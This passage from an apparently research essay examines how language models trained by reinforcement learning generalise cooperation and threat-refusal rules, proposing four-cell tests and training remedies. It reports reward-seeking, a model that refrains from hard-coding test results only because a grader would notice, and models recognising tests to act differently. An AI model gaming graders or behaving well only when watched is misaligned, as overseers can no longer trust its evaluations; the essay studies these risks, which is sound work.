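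| Cooperating only with exact copies (cue: identical model and prompt; basis: linked choices) | An exact copy that shares the model's random draws | An exact copy whose answer the experimenter replaces with a coin toss | An updated version that matches 95 times in 100 | An unrelated program that picks at random |
| Refusing deals (cue: a demand worded as a condition; basis: harm that only serves to influence the listener) | A blackmailer who will publish private files unless the target pays | A supplier who will sell to another buyer unless the customer pays 60 | A firm that starts fires and then offers to keep a shop safe from them | A shop's ordinary price list |

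Earlier experiments covered only parts of this table. Kundu and colleagues used dice and coin scores, which belong in the "cue only" column. Perrault and Wilder compared a continuation with a fork, changing the wording but keeping the stated facts the same.

Suppose an experimenter records how often a model cooperates in each cell or, in the last row, how often it refuses. These invented percentages show what five rules would produce:

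| Rule | Cue and basis | Cue only | Basis only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the basis | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Require both | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept either | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Mostly the cue, partly the basis | 95 | 65 | 35 | 5 |

A test in which the cue and basis are always both present or both absent uses only the first and last columns, where all five rules look the same. If the four percentages are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right, the average effect of adding the cue is ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*))/2, and the average effect of adding the basis is ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))/2. The two-column test measures only the sum of these effects, *a* − *d*. That sum is 90 points in every row, but in the last row 60 of those points come from the cue and 30 from the basis.

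Average effects can also hide which rule was learned. "Require both" and "accept either" each produce an average effect of 45 points for the cue and 45 for the basis, although the first rule rejects good partners and the second accepts bad ones. The experimenter therefore has to look at the results for all four combinations of cue and basis.

With 100 answers per cell, a rate of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to tell these patterns apart. The answers should come from many wordings, because 100 answers to one wording may reflect a quirk of that wording. A model that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will defect in every cell of the first two tests, so those tests can't show how it would treat resemblance if it ever cooperated.

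### Predicting what an agent will learn to follow

Knowing before training which feature a system will pick up would save work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the May 2026 study of agents trained in one or two stages to pursue particular objects, tries to predict this. In small mazes, an agent earned a point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for each move that didn't reach it. Many agents trained in mazes that also held a decoy object, which earned nothing. The researchers tested each of the 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

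The method gives every colour and shape a value, adds these to get an object's value, and simulates how training changes them. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until the goal is worth 1. Training on a red diamond therefore gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5 at that point, so later training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would value the cross shape at 0.5, twice as much. The real agents showed the same pattern. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened that feature and taught the agents much less about the new one.

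Something similar might happen to a language model that first learns to cooperate with players that resemble it. If linked players in later training also resemble it, that training might mostly strengthen its response to resemblance.

The researchers measured fit with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes (first object, second object or neither) match the observed ones. It averaged 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely. Fitting values directly to each agent's own choices, instead of predicting them from its training, gave 0.125. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted those with two stages fairly well, averaging 0.185 against 0.378 for guessing. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse.

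The method also identified the object an agent preferred in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when the researchers left out attempts that reached neither object. Both percentages include agents used in the fitting, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

All the agents used one kind of network and one training method, and the researchers already knew every feature that could matter. Even their finding that shape usually matters more than colour may not hold elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time.

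The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two measures to predict how common a behaviour will become in a language model during reinforcement learning: how common it is beforehand, and how many standard deviations higher its rewards are than those of the alternatives in the same group. Using both gave better predictions than using starting frequency alone. In the earlier example of 12 cooperating and 4 defecting answers from Kimi, the defecting answers scored about 2.3 standard deviations higher, so a developer could have expected a large change. But two rules that make the same choices in training receive the same rewards, so the one the model uses more often at the start will probably remain more common.

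### Adding cases that separate cue from basis

The most direct remedy is to add "cue only" and "basis only" cases to training, so that the rules no longer lead to the same rewards. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to ignore it, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Agents in a second game needed much more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is nearby, whereas a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level. If so, a few cases that separate cue and basis completely may help more than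 many that separate them slightly. The games differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A training run as long as Kimi's has 70 steps of 32 prompts, so 2% would be about 45 prompts. Nobody has tested whether that many is enough to change a language model's decision rule.

The rewards also have to favour the intended choice. If the training program still scored each of Kimi's answers against a fixed group of others, defecting would still score higher, so adding near-copies would not teach Kimi to cooperate with them. The program could instead make the near-copy repeat Kimi's move 95% of the time. Cooperating would then score higher, but Kimi's move would now cause the near-copy's, so a CDT agent that knew how the program worked would cooperate too.

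A model that wrongly refuses deals is easier to correct, because a developer can reward it for accepting a supplier's good terms and refusing a blackmailer's demands. The developer can also apply special instructions only after a separate step has detected a threat, as in the three-step method for surrogate goals.

### Variety and reward-seeking

More varied training may have the drawback of favouring reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer than competing strategies and still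 overtake them if training is varied enough.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 training updates are spread evenly across 100 environments, and each update makes the strategies it reinforces 1% more common relative to the others. Only 10 updates reinforce a trick that works in just one environment, so it grows by about 10%. All 1,000 reinforce reward-seeking, which grows about 21,000-fold. Even if reward-seeking started a thousand times rarer than the trick, it would end up about 19 times as common. With a single environment, every update would reinforce both strategies equally, and reward-seeking would remain rare.

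A reward-seeker can behave well for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing the expected test results into its program, but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Such a model could choose correctly in all four cells during training, then choose differently after deployment if it expected a different grader.

Separating cases can still be useful despite the prediction. A developer can add them by changing only the other player in the game, which adds little variety compared with hundreds of unrelated tasks. They also directly lower the cue rule's score. Variety should help the intended rule too, because that rule works in every game with linked choices, but reward-seeking works both in those games and in coding tasks.

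Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained each to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate this effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both studies compared earlier and later versions of a model, so neither directly tests the effect of variety.

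The same method could supplement the four-cell test. An experimenter could train one version of a model to believe that its grader favours cooperating with near-copies, and another to believe that the grader favours defecting. The two versions should make the same choice if the model has learned a rule about links, and different choices if it is seeking reward.

### Explaining the rewarded behaviour in the prompt

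Inoculation prompting is a way to limit how far an unwanted behaviour spreads. During training, the developer includes a request for the behaviour, which the rewards already favour, in the prompt, then removes the request afterwards. If the model has learned to behave that way because of the request, it should stop without it. Redwood Research suggests that the technique can also help models with good motives earn nearly as much reward as reward-seekers.

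The researchers who trained Kimi propose telling the model to reason by causal decision theory (CDT) in the training games, in the hope that it wouldn't do so elsewhere. They haven't tested this, and they warn that it could backfire if the instruction produces more CDT reasoning for training to reinforce but doesn't confine that reasoning to the games.

They also consider the opposite instruction, to choose the policy the model would want all its copies to follow. In the standard game, every copy would then cooperate, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 2, and each copy cooperates with probability *p*, the copies average 3*p* − 2*p*² points each. The best policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, which averages 1.125 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Training would have some defecting answers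 to reinforce, and a model that can't randomise reliably could drift towards always defecting. The researchers suggest giving the model a random number generator.

To keep the model from refusing ordinary deals, developers could state in the training prompt that every message in the exercise comes from an extortionist. The model might then learn to refuse conditional demands only when it has that information, though this too is untested.

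### Writing the intended rule down

A developer can also train a model on a document that states the rule and the reason for it. Unlike a grade, the document distinguishes between rules that give the same answer in every training case. It could explain that a shared name is not enough reason to cooperate, and that the model's own choice must be strong enough evidence of the other player's choice. For threats, it could instruct the model to check whether the speaker would carry out the harm even if nobody could give in.

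The experiment on o3 offers some indirect support, because training on documents about what the grader wanted affected later versions' choices. But those documents described other people's wishes rather than a rule for the model to apply. A model may also repeat a rule without following it, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do when it endorsed functional decision theory and then kept its credits.

Later training could weaken the rule as well. In the maze experiments, values learned in the first stage often persisted through a second stage with a different goal, but Kimi's opinion of CDT changed after only 70 training steps. A developer should therefore repeat the four-cell test after the last stage of training, using cases that appear in neither the document nor the training games.

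### Recognised tests and unknown cues

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this recognition has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. A model that can infer the desired result can follow the basis in all four cells just for the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Placing the cases inside longer tasks, such as a week of simulated purchasing, would make them harder to recognise as tests.

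The test also covers only cues that the developer has thought of. Even in CoinRun, an agent that ran to the right might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. Testing three possible cues along with the basis takes 16 cells, compared with 4 for a single cue.

Finally, the developer has to identify the basis. For a supplier's letter, that means finding out what the supplier would do if nobody could give in to its demand. For a near-copy, it means measuring how strongly the two choices are linked and deciding whether a link without causation is a reason to cooperate.
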